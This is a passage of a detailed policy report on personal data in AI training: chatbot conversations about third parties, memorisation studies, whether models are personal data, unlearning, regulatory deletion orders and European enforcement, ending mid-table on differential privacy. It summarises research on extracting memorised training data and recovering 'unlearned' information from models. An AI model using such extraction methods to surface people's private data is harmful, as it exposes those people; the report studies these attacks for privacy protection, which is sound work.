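The sister can switch training off, avoid rating responses and delete her chats, but her brother can do none of this. If she leaves the setting on, his diagnosis can enter the training data. She would also be the one to give separate consent under China's companion rules. Article 16 of those rules, in the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, refers to the user's own sensitive information, so it may not cover his, although the PIPL's general rules still would.

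When a chatbot user mentions other people in a conversation, their legal rights are as hard to exercise against the chatbot company as against a web scraper. To act on an objection under the GDPR, the company would have to search users' private conversations for the objector's name. Developers could protect third parties better by removing their names and health details from all conversations before training, which would work even if the people mentioned never found out.

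Workers are in a different position because their employer holds the account. OpenAI trains on conversations from its business, education and healthcare services only if the organisation opts in. Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded its commercial services. King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tier system, in which business customers get by default the privacy that consumers have to ask for. These policies also show that developers can run an opt-in system when their customers insist on one.

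However, the employer makes this choice, and workers may have no say. A European employer that shared its staff's conversations would need its own lawful basis, and regulators rarely accept employees' consent as freely given. Administrators can also read the conversations in an OpenAI business account, so an employee who wants to hide a question from the employer may use a personal account, where the consumer defaults apply. If she pastes in a customer's complaint, the customer's data can end up in the training set without the employer's agreement.

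Agents that read email and files add to the problem, since most of an inbox was written by other people. OpenAI counts data from connected services as user content, which it may train on when the training setting is on. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies it into the conversation, but it includes data from Claude for Chrome, its browser agent. Anthropic could therefore treat the same email differently depending on whether Claude reads it through a connected service or on a web page.

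Suppose the brother emails his sister his test results, and she asks an agent to find the date of his next appointment. He wrote to her in confidence and does not know that she uses an agent. If she later disconnects her mailbox from ChatGPT, the agent can no longer open new messages. But according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, any data the agent has already used stays with the conversation until she deletes it.

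## Can a person's data be removed after training?

Switching off training in a chatbot's settings does not change models already trained on earlier conversations. The same problem arises when someone withdraws consent or objects to the use of their data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in several situations, such as when they withdraw consent and the controller has no other lawful basis, or when the controller used their data unlawfully. A developer can delete a post from its stored dataset, but it is much less clear whether the law also requires the developer to change the trained model, and whether the developer could do so.

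### How much do models memorise?

A language model does not keep a copy of each document it was trained on, but training fits its parameters to some passages so closely that it can reproduce them. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use the term "extraction" for getting the text back out.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Some of the higher figures may include text that a model could have guessed. To separate memorised text from predictable text, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training ended. The model completed the next ten tokens word for word in 7.54% of the training passages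 and in up to 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. Up to about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Repeating personal data in the training set makes a model much more likely to memorise it. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven models whose training data included the emails of the energy company Enron, and checked the models' output against 86,689 real addresses. They recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appeared once in the training data (0.2%), but 1,191 of the 4,422 that appeared at least 50 times (26.9%). The rate for phone numbers rose similarly, from 1.4% to 26.3%.

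Larger models also memorise more. Makhlouf and colleagues tested a family of models that differed only in size, and recovered about 40 times as many addresses per test from one model as from another a ninth its size. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* reports a similar pattern for 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Each model received the text that came just before each item in training, which an outsider would rarely have. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%.

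These studies observed existing models, whereas Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test in *Hubble*, inserting invented biographies and other passages into training data up to 256 times each. They confirmed the effects of repetition and model size, and found that a larger training corpus weakens memorisation of the same passage. Models retained little of the text that appeared only in the first quarter of pre-training, and most of what appeared in the last quarter.

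Chatbot conversations are a concern because fine-tuning comes after all of this. Rarity may protect people less during fine-tuning, because *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared was a poor predictor of whether a fine-tuned model memorised it.

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages and found that models reproduced them mostly when the prompt made the answer easy to guess. For example, a model can often guess an email address from a person's name and employer. When the researchers excluded such cases, the success rate fell to nearly zero. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's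 biggest models. Guessing also cannot easily explain why Makhlouf and colleagues recovered frequently repeated phone numbers much more often than rare ones.

The carers' post probably exists in one or two copies, so a large model is unlikely to have memorised it word for word. The risk would rise if other sites republished it. Rewording the copies would not necessarily help, since Wei and colleagues could still retrieve details from models trained on a biography only in paraphrase.

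Commercial safeguards reduce the extraction of training data but do not rule it out. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 experiments that recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The novel is famous and has many copies online, and the researchers recovered far less of most other books they tried.

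### Does a model contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself, so storing or sharing the model needs a lawful basis. If the model contains no personal data, people's rights cover only the training dataset and the chatbot's inputs and answers.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the second view in a discussion paper of July 2024. Training breaks text into tokens and turns the relations between them into numerical weights. The commissioner argued that these weights record no information about any particular person, so storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. On this view, the brother could ask a chatbot's operator to stop it from giving out his diagnosis, but could not demand a change to the model. Unlawful training would not make the later use of the model unlawful. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar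 conclusion in 2023, comparing models to statistical reports.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) makes the opposing case that a language model can itself be personal data. It argues that the GDPR covers personal data in any format. A JPEG file, for example, can hold a person's face even though nobody can see the face in its raw code. Unlike a statistical report, a model can return information about a named individual when asked. Information can be personal data even if it is partly wrong.

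To support their argument, Nolte and colleagues located and edited what a model had stored about the president of the United States. The experiment shows that models store facts about people, but the training data mentions the president constantly. Nolte and colleagues maintain that the argument applies to everyone. The Enron results suggest otherwise, because a model that has stored a great deal about public figures may have stored nothing about a private person mentioned only once.

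The EDPB's 2024 opinion takes a position between the two. It accepts that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, but the developer has to demonstrate this case by case. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data of people in the training set or obtain it through ordinary questions, even by accident, considering all the means reasonably likely to be used. Supervisory authorities can look at how the developer selected and filtered the data, how well the model resists known attacks, and what the developer documented. A model built to provide information about the people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

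Nolte and colleagues call this a very high bar. How high depends largely on what counts as reasonable means. Cooper and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that only 12.3% would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting the least accessible memorised passages would take a user sending a thousand requests a second several times the age of the universe. A court could reasonably treat such passages as out of reach, but it might judge differently if the developer had published the model's parameters, because people who have them can search in more ways than chatbot users can.

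The EDPB's test also applies to the model as a whole, while a deletion request concerns one person. A model that reproduces a thousand strangers' email addresses is not anonymous, but it may hold nothing about the brother, and if it does hold something, he would find it hard to prove. Wei and colleagues tested four standard methods for telling whether a biography had been in the training data. For biographies that appeared once, the methods scored between 0.52 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

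California's Assembly Bill 1008, signed in September 2024, added the CCPA's clause on AI systems that can output personal information. Under that clause, which has applied since January 2025, a Californian's rights can in principle extend to a model. Because the CCPA gives people so little control over scraped data, the amendment matters more for the sister's chatbot conversations than for the forum post. It does not specify what a business must do to a model when someone requests deletion.

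In the copyright case *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that a text memorised in a model's parameters can be an infringing copy. The ruling is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view, because the court found that a model can contain a particular text even though it stores only numbers. It does not bind data protection authorities, however, and was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it.

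### Four ways to honour a deletion request

| Method | Effect on the current model | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the data out of the next training run | None | Searching the dataset for the data and its copies | The current model stays in use |
| Filter the answers | The model keeps the data, but users no longer see it | Very little per answer, for as long as the model is in use | Anyone who holds the model itself can do without the filter |
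| Machine unlearning | Changes some parameters | Probably thousands of dollars for each batch of requests, plus testing | The information may come back, and other knowledge suffers |
| Full retraining | Replaces the model | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Cost and time |

Leaving the data out of the next model's training is the easiest method if the developer can find the data. A chatbot company can look up the sister's conversations by her account. To find the brother, it would have to search for his name and work out which results concern him, and it might miss copies and paraphrases. He would also have to wait for the next model, although developers now replace their models often.

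Filtering a model's output takes effect immediately. If a man asks a developer to delete his name and diagnosis, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or use software to check each answer for those details. Nolte and colleagues suggest that some providers may not need to remove data from a model if they filter its output. But a simple filter would also block harmless answers about other people with the same name, and the developer has to store the man's name and diagnosis to keep the filter running.

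Machine unlearning is a family of methods that try to remove the influence of particular data by adjusting a finished model. Developers find it attractive because, by a rough calculation, it is cheap. Suppose a developer wants to remove 1,000 passages of 500 tokens each and runs through them ten times. That is 5 million tokens, or one three-millionth of the 15 trillion on which the Swiss team trained Apertus. If the original training cost 100 million dollars, unlearning at the same cost per token would cost about 33 dollars. Trying out settings and protecting the model's other abilities could multiply that a hundredfold, to about 3,300 dollars.

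Retraining without the data is the only method that reliably removes its influence, provided that the developer finds every copy. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that training a large model once can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If a developer spent $200 million to honour 10,000 requests together, each request would cost $20,000. Since developers train new models anyway, it would be cheaper to leave the data out of the next model and withdraw the old one by a fixed date.

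Under Article 47 of China's PIPL, if deleting data is technically difficult, the handler must stop all processing except storage and security measures. If this rule were applied literally to a model that contains someone's information, the developer would have to take the model out of service. A softer reading would let the developer keep the model running and filter its answers, but the article does not mention models.

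### Does unlearning remove the information?

In most tests of unlearning, researchers teach a model facts about invented people, apply a method to remove some of those facts, and compare the result with a model that never learned them. They also check that the model still performs well on other questions.

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports results for seven unlearning methods on an English-language test of whether data has been removed. On each of three models, only one method, which Lizzo and Heck developed, both passed the test and left the model nearly as capable as before. Two others made the models useless.

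Lizzo and Heck then asked Llama 3 about the same facts in other languages. After they had removed the facts in English, the model passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi's own script. Removing the facts in Hindi carried over even less well to the other languages. They think the model stores each fact partly in parameters that all languages share and partly in parameters specific to one language. They tested only one method across languages, on invented facts, so the size of the gap may differ for real data.

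Information that seems to have been removed from a model can come back when a question is reworded. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that existing tests miss facts that resurface when people ask indirectly. Nolte and colleagues edited a model to name the French president as the US president, but a differently worded question still produced the original answer.

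A model may still hold information that no longer appears in its answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that supposedly forgotten information returned after a little further training, which suggests that the unlearning methods had suppressed the answers without removing the information. *PrivUn* (2026) cites work in which a few of the original examples were enough to restore such information. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering private information without further training, from the scores a model gives to possible next words.

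Unlearning can also remove too much. Wei and colleagues tested three methods on pre-training data, which is closer to a real deletion request than testing on facts added later. They took biographies that each appeared 256 times and tried to remove half while keeping the other half. None of the methods succeeded. As they removed the targeted biographies, they also damaged the ones meant to stay. For the brother, this could mean that a developer can remove his details only by making the model worse at answering questions about other people.

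The value of unlearning therefore depends on who has access to the model. If people can use it only through a company's chatbot, suppressing the brother's diagnosis protects him from nearly everyone, much as a filter would. Suppression protects him much less if people can download the model, because they can then train it further. Lizzo and Heck point out that no test can certify deletion, because a test covers only the ways of asking that the testers tried. A developer that told the brother it had erased his data from its model could not prove it.

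The law may not require deleting the data from the model. The EDPB's test requires only that extraction be very unlikely with reasonable means, and good suppression in a closed product might meet that test. The Council's proposed AI article would go further for sensitive data, letting a company keep such data out of the model's answers if deletion were technically impossible.

### What happens if the training was unlawful?

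A developer may also have had no lawful basis for the training. The EDPB's 2024 opinion considers three scenarios to work out what this means for later use of the model.

If a company unlawfully trains a model that still contains personal data and then offers it as a chatbot, the supervisory authority has to decide case by case whether development and deployment serve separate purposes and how far the original breach affects the deployment. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the chatbot, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test.

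A company that deploys another developer's model is responsible for its own use of it. The EDPB expects the company to check before deployment whether the developer trained the model unlawfully, by looking at where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. This is difficult when developers publish only general summaries of their data, and a small firm can do little more than ask the developer.

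If the developer makes the model anonymous before deployment, the GDPR no longer applies to it, so an earlier breach of the regulation does not affect the model's later use. Data that users type into the chatbot would still fall under the GDPR. Hamburg's data protection commissioner would in effect treat every language model as anonymous, while the EDPB requires proof for each one.

This last scenario could let a developer keep the benefit of unlawful training as long as the model does not leak personal data, but the authority can still punish the training itself. According to the EDPB, the authority can impose fines and order the developer to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset, the whole dataset or even the model. Any order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether the developer could repair the damage by other means, such as retraining the model.

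### Model deletion orders in the United States

The FTC has ordered several companies to destroy models built on data they had obtained or used improperly, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC's complaint, it told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most of them. The company combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face templates it had made without users' express consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed wholly or partly with users' photos.

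In the next case, the FTC accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting children's information without proper parental consent through Kurbo, a weight-loss app it offered to users as young as eight. In 2022 the company agreed to pay 1.5 million dollars, delete the information and destroy any models derived from it.

In December 2023 the FTC reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the system's photos and any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It also accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

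All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC can force a company to destroy a model. The models were also narrow, so Everalbum and Rite Aid could lose their face recognition software without affecting millions of people who relied on it for other things.

### Could regulators order the deletion of a foundation model?

The wording of the Everalbum order would cover a foundation model. The order applied to models developed "in whole or in part" with the users' data, even if they were also trained on public images. On the same reading, a company would have to delete an entire model if just one conversation among trillions of training tokens had been collected unlawfully.

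A regulator would have to find a breach of the law before ordering a developer to remove data. In the United States, scraping a public post rarely breaks any privacy law, so a case would more likely involve conversations from users who had opted out, or children's data collected without parental consent. A developer usually adds conversations during fine-tuning and keeps earlier versions of the model. It could delete the fine-tuned version, return to the version saved before the conversations were added, and repeat the later training without them. Such an order is realistic because this would cost far less than training a new model from scratch.

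Unlawful data in pre-training is a harder case because every later version builds on the pre-trained model. Deleting that model and its later versions would mean losing an investment of perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars and cutting off every user, often because of a tiny share of the data. A European authority would have trouble justifying deletion as proportionate if the developer could filter the answers and leave the data out of the next model. The authority would have a stronger case against a company that had deliberately trained on a large body of unlawful data or kept using the model after a regulator told it to stop.

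A deletion order also has limited effect once a developer has published a model's parameters, as the Apertus team and Meta have done. The developer can destroy its own copy and ask hosting sites to remove theirs, which would stop most new downloads. Rite Aid could contact the third parties that held its data, but the publisher of an open model does not know everyone who has downloaded it. Many of those people will have adapted the model and shared the result.

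European law could treat each company that holds a copy as a separate controller. Nolte and colleagues argue that downloading or storing such a model already counts as processing personal data. If they are right, an authority could act against each company, though it would have to find them first. Under the Hamburg data protection authority's view, merely storing the model would not give an authority grounds to act. Under either view, the GDPR would not cover someone who runs the model at home for private use, because it exempts purely personal or household activities.

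## Has enforcement changed what developers do?

Regulators have rarely used their strongest powers against the developers of foundation models. The FTC's deletion orders concerned narrow models built on customers' data, and a court overturned the only European fine over the launch of ChatGPT. But several developers changed their practices after temporary bans, court applications or talks with a regulator. Most of these changes helped people with accounts, while people who appear in scraped pages got a notice and a form.

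### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began an investigation that extended to how OpenAI trained its models. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop using the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there.

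The regulator recounts what followed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined the company. On 11 April it offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. Five of them concerned training. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice about training that also addressed people who did not use ChatGPT
- let those people object to the use of their data
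- let them have false information corrected or, if that was impossible, deleted
- stop citing its contract with users as the lawful basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead
- let users object too, if it chose legitimate interest

OpenAI chose legitimate interest as its legal basis. On 25 April it gave users everywhere a setting that kept new conversations out of training. On 28 April it reported that it had published the notice and added a form for objections and deletion requests and an opt-out for conversations, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

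The block led OpenAI to add new options within a month, but it did not stop the company from training on scraped personal data. In November 2023 OpenAI told the regulator that it could not exclude personal information in advance, because its models needed that information to learn how language works and to answer questions.

### What the fine punished

Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros on 2 November 2024 and published the decision that December. The fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover, according to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025). The regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", SecurityWeek reported.

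Most of the violations had little to do with consent. OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to the Italian regulator, had not checked users' ages, and had told people too little about training. When it was ordered to run a public information campaign, it gave a newspaper interview and ran adverts without the regulator's agreement.

The regulator found only that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a lawful basis before it started training. The first draft of its impact assessment dated from February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, and its written assessment of legitimate interest was undated. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had begun as a free research preview, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans were using it as a service. The regulator also remarked that OpenAI had not shown why it did not need consent, and OpenAI answered that nobody had asked it to show this.

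As Chiara explains, the Italian regulator left its Irish counterpart to decide whether legitimate interest was a good enough basis. Even if the courts had upheld the fine against OpenAI, which was for choosing and documenting its lawful basis too late, that would not have settled whether training needs consent.

### The one-stop-shop rule

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the supervisory authority of the country where it has its main establishment. This lead authority investigates and decides in cooperation with the other national authorities. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it separately.

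OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It registered an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as the company's single establishment in the EU. The Italian regulator opened its penalty proceedings three weeks before that recognition and issued the fine nearly nine months after it.

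In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), so OpenAI never paid. The court accepted the first of the company's ten objections, that Italy no longer had the power to decide, and did not examine the other nine.

The dispute was about who handles cases already under way when a company acquires a lead authority. The Italian regulator kept the violations that were over by February 2024 and sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that pending cases move to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already made a final decision. The court added that judges should not have to analyse a violation to find out who may judge it, and noted that other national authorities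 had handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish commission to take up the allegations. Christakis and Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), doubt that it can. Its authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist at the time of the launch, so there may now be no regulator able to punish what OpenAI did before February 2024. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice should decide the question.

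The Irish commission can presumably still examine anything OpenAI continues to do, including its reliance on legitimate interest. But OpenAI collected the data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before February 2024, so if Christakis and Monga are right, that scraping could fall into the gap.

The court's reasons became public on 28 May 2026. In June, PPC Land wrote that the Italian regulator could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment and lists no appeal or Irish decision.

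### What the Irish regulator has done

Ireland hosts the European headquarters of many large technology companies, so its Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for most of the developers relevant here. The commission prefers to talk to them before they launch a product. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this approach as voluntary supervision, separate from its formal inquiries. Between 2021 and 2025 it discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Such talks led Meta to pause training on public posts for a year.

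The commission's first court case over AI training was against X, formerly Twitter. X began using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok in May 2024 but did not offer an opt-out until July. In August the commission applied urgently to the Irish High Court. X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that commitment permanent. Those posts stayed out of later training, but X had already been using them for almost three months.

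The promise did not settle whether X may train on public posts in general. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into that question. A further inquiry, announced in February 2026, concerns sexualised images made with Grok rather than training (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

In November 2026 the commission intervened again, this time over Grok Bot, an AI agent. X had trained models on information the agent had gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a report by POLITICO. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, but as in 2024, the commission intervened after training had already taken place.

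The Data Protection Commission acted sooner with other companies. On 4 December 2026, its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies had planned to train on data that agents extract from private messages, but had promised not to. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about sensitive data, but talks about that data continue.

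This would protect the brother better than anything else regulators have won. If his sister's agent reads the test results he emailed her, those results should stay out of training even though he never objected. But the commission did not name the companies or publish the commitments, so outsiders cannot check whether his sister's agent belongs to one of those companies.

Individual complaints have achieved less. In June 2023 someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all personal data about them that it had used for training, and later complained to the Dutch regulator, which passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission. According to the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said that its training data has no index of people, and that it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but would not find every mention of a person this way. It searched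 for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It then promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

The commission closed the case in May 2025, almost two years after the request. A filter like this would do little for the brother, because the carers' post doesn't include his email address.

The commission imposes large fines, but not for training. It completed four large inquiries in 2025 and imposed fines of just over 530 million euros, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary. Nearly all of that was a single fine against TikTok over transfers of data to China. PPC Land cites an estimate by noyb that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of the fines it has announced against large companies. Much of the rest is under appeal in court, so the companies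 may still pay.

### DeepSeek and Clearview AI

Companies without a European establishment are legally the most exposed, since any national regulator can act against them, but they are the hardest to make comply.

On 30 January 2025, the Italian regulator ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The chatbot had gained millions of downloads within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The block, still in force in March 2026, keeps some Italians' conversations away from DeepSeek but does not cover Italian web pages that the company may have scraped. Italians can also still run DeepSeek's models without the app, because the company publishes the models' parameters.

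About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek. Christakis and Monga point out that if DeepSeek opened an office in the EU and had it recognised a month before an authority fined it, the Court of Rome's reasoning would invalidate that fine too.

Clearview AI is a face-search company, not a foundation model developer, but its case is the clearest test of how fines affect a scraper that stays outside Europe. Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022. France added 5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed 30.5 million in 2024. These fines total about 96 million euros. Clearview called the Dutch fine unenforceable, and none of these regulators has reported collecting the money. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria, arguing that it had ignored the fines. Britain's 7.5 million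 pound fine has been in litigation for years over whether British law applies to the company.

Illinois got further with a consent law that lets people sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies in the United States, and to stop selling it to Illinois police for five years. It also agreed to keep a form that lets Illinois residents block searches for their faces. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate class settlement that gave people in the database a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million. They got no cash up front and will be paid only if Clearview is sold, goes public or hands over part of its revenue.

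### China and the United States

Chinese regulators have run campaigns on AI but have published little about training data. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China reported action against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against AI misuse that began in April. The total does not separate out cases involving training data, or personal information in that data.

In May 2025, a national cybersecurity centre listed 35 apps that it found had collected personal information unlawfully, including the chatbots of Zhipu and Moonshot, two leading model developers. The findings concerned data the apps took from their own users, not scraped pages. The checks that developers undergo before release may keep more personal information out of models, but their results are not public.

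In the United States, people sued OpenAI and Google in 2023 for training on scraped personal data. Neither case led to a ruling on whether that was lawful. In May 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a case against OpenAI because the complaint was so long and full of irrelevant allegations that he could not assess the claims. In June another judge dismissed a similar case against Google for much the same reason, and the plaintiffs returned with only copyright claims.

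The suits against Clearview went better because the plaintiffs could rely on the Illinois biometric law. Early in the case, in 2022, a federal judge rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected its use of the photographs. Plaintiffs suing over ordinary text have no comparable statute.

### Did the pressure work?

| Case | Was data kept out of training? | What else changed? | Money paid |
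|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy | Only for people who objected or opted out | Notice, objection form, age check | None; the court annulled the fine |
| Meta's public posts | For almost a year, then only for people who objected | Clearer notices and a simpler form | None |
| X's public posts | Yes, for posts from May to August 2024 | Formal inquiry since 2025 | None |
| X's Grok Bot | Yes, from November 2026, after training had begun | Nothing announced | None |
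| Private messages read by agents | Yes, before training, if the companies keep their word | Talks on sensitive data continue | None |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Conversations of Italian users, as far as the block works | No service in Italy | None |
| Clearview in Europe | No | Nothing known | None reported |
| Clearview in Illinois | No | Fewer customers, and a form for residents | A stake in the company, no cash up front |

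The law professor Theodore Christakis sums up the European record in the title of his essay "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", written for the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). He counts final decisions about ChatGPT's launch period, so his count leaves out the Italian regulator's 2026 fine of 158,000 euros against another chatbot company, Character.AI, over its handling of data and its protection of minors, which Multiplayer.it reported. Shortly after the fine against OpenAI, a representative of another European authority told Christakis that its own decision on OpenAI was ready, but by March 2026 no other authority had published one.

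Christakis nevertheless argues that regulators achieved a good deal without fines. He points to OpenAI's notice and opt-out, Meta's revised plan and X's promise, and says the companies would not have done these things voluntarily. Nobody can observe what they would have done, but some evidence supports his view. OpenAI made its changes within weeks of losing access to Italy. Meta gives Europeans a form for objecting to training, while the Stanford researchers found no clear way for Meta's American chatbot users to opt out in 2025.

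PPC Land is more pessimistic about the same events. It concludes that a foreign developer can launch in Europe without an office, put up with temporary measures, and open a subsidiary in the country of its choice before any regulator reaches a final decision, while keeping what its models learned in the meantime.

Each account is right about a different group of people. Regulators have had success with data a company holds through its own service, such as posts, chats and messages, because the company knows where that data is and can leave it out of training. For scraped data, they have won notices and objection forms, which help only people who know they are in the training set. The remedies Christakis praises for scraped data are the kind of self-management that Solove criticises. None of the cases in the table made a developer ask for consent before scraping or remove what a model had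 already learned.

Timing also mattered. The private-message commitments came before training, while X had already trained on the data when the commission stepped in. The commission can act early only if a developer shares its plans or the commission learns of them some other way, and companies take part in its supervision voluntarily. A developer that scrapes the web from outside the EU need not tell the commission anything until the product reaches European users, by which time the model is finished.

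## Which other mechanisms could govern training data?

Some alternatives to consent, notices and objection forms would place duties on developers regardless of what individuals choose. Others would let groups decide together.

The brother's situation suggests four tests for other mechanisms. A mechanism should work without anyone contacting him and protect people who never had a choice. It should also take effect before training, because removing data afterwards is unreliable, and bind developers in other countries.

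### Excluding sources and filtering data

The simplest duty is to leave some data out. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB advises developers to skip sites that minors mainly use, sites built around financial or location data, and publications that could expose someone to abuse or violence. It also suggests excluding online directories where anyone can look up a person's address, because the people listed may not realise how easily they can be found.

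If a law made such exclusions compulsory and added patient and carer forums to the list, developers that obeyed it would not collect the sister's post. Nobody would have to identify the brother or judge whether a sentence describes his health, which software does badly. A regulator could check compliance by comparing the developer's list of sources with the list of excluded sites.

The main objection to excluding patient forums is that they contain knowledge about living with an illness that medical publishers rarely print, so a model trained without them might help carers less. Fan and colleagues found that models' medical knowledge declined when publishers' refusals took effect, but they did not test the loss of patient forums. Site lists also miss personal details on general sites. If the sister had written about her brother on a travel blog, the developer would again have to rely on filters,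 which make errors.

Removing duplicates takes little effort by comparison, and the Enron results suggest it would help, because models were far more likely to memorise addresses that appeared many times. The EDPB lists the removal of duplicates among its safeguards against memorisation. It works best on exact copies and could miss a reworded copy of the post.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single item of data can affect the result of a computation. Let D be a training set and D′ the same set without one item. A training procedure M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of models that it might produce,

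Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The parameter δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed it.

Under differential privacy with ε = 2, including an item in the training data can make any outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely, ignoring δ. An attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain passage was in the training set could raise that estimate to at most 7%, however they study the model. An attacker who starts at 50% could reach at most 88%. The limit still holds if people download the model and train it further, which none of the unlearning methods can guarantee.

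In ordinary training, each batch of examples shifts the model's parameters. In differentially private training, the developer calculates each example's shift separately, caps its size, adds the shifts together and then adds random noise. The cap limits how much any one example can affect the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Batches have to be very large, or the noise would hide the general patterns too.

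Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with differential privacy, on 13 trillion tokens. The researchers used batches of about 518,000 passages and achieved ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. To test for memorisation, they gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches. The earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, had all memorised some text.

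The model's quality suffered, as these scores in per cent show.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
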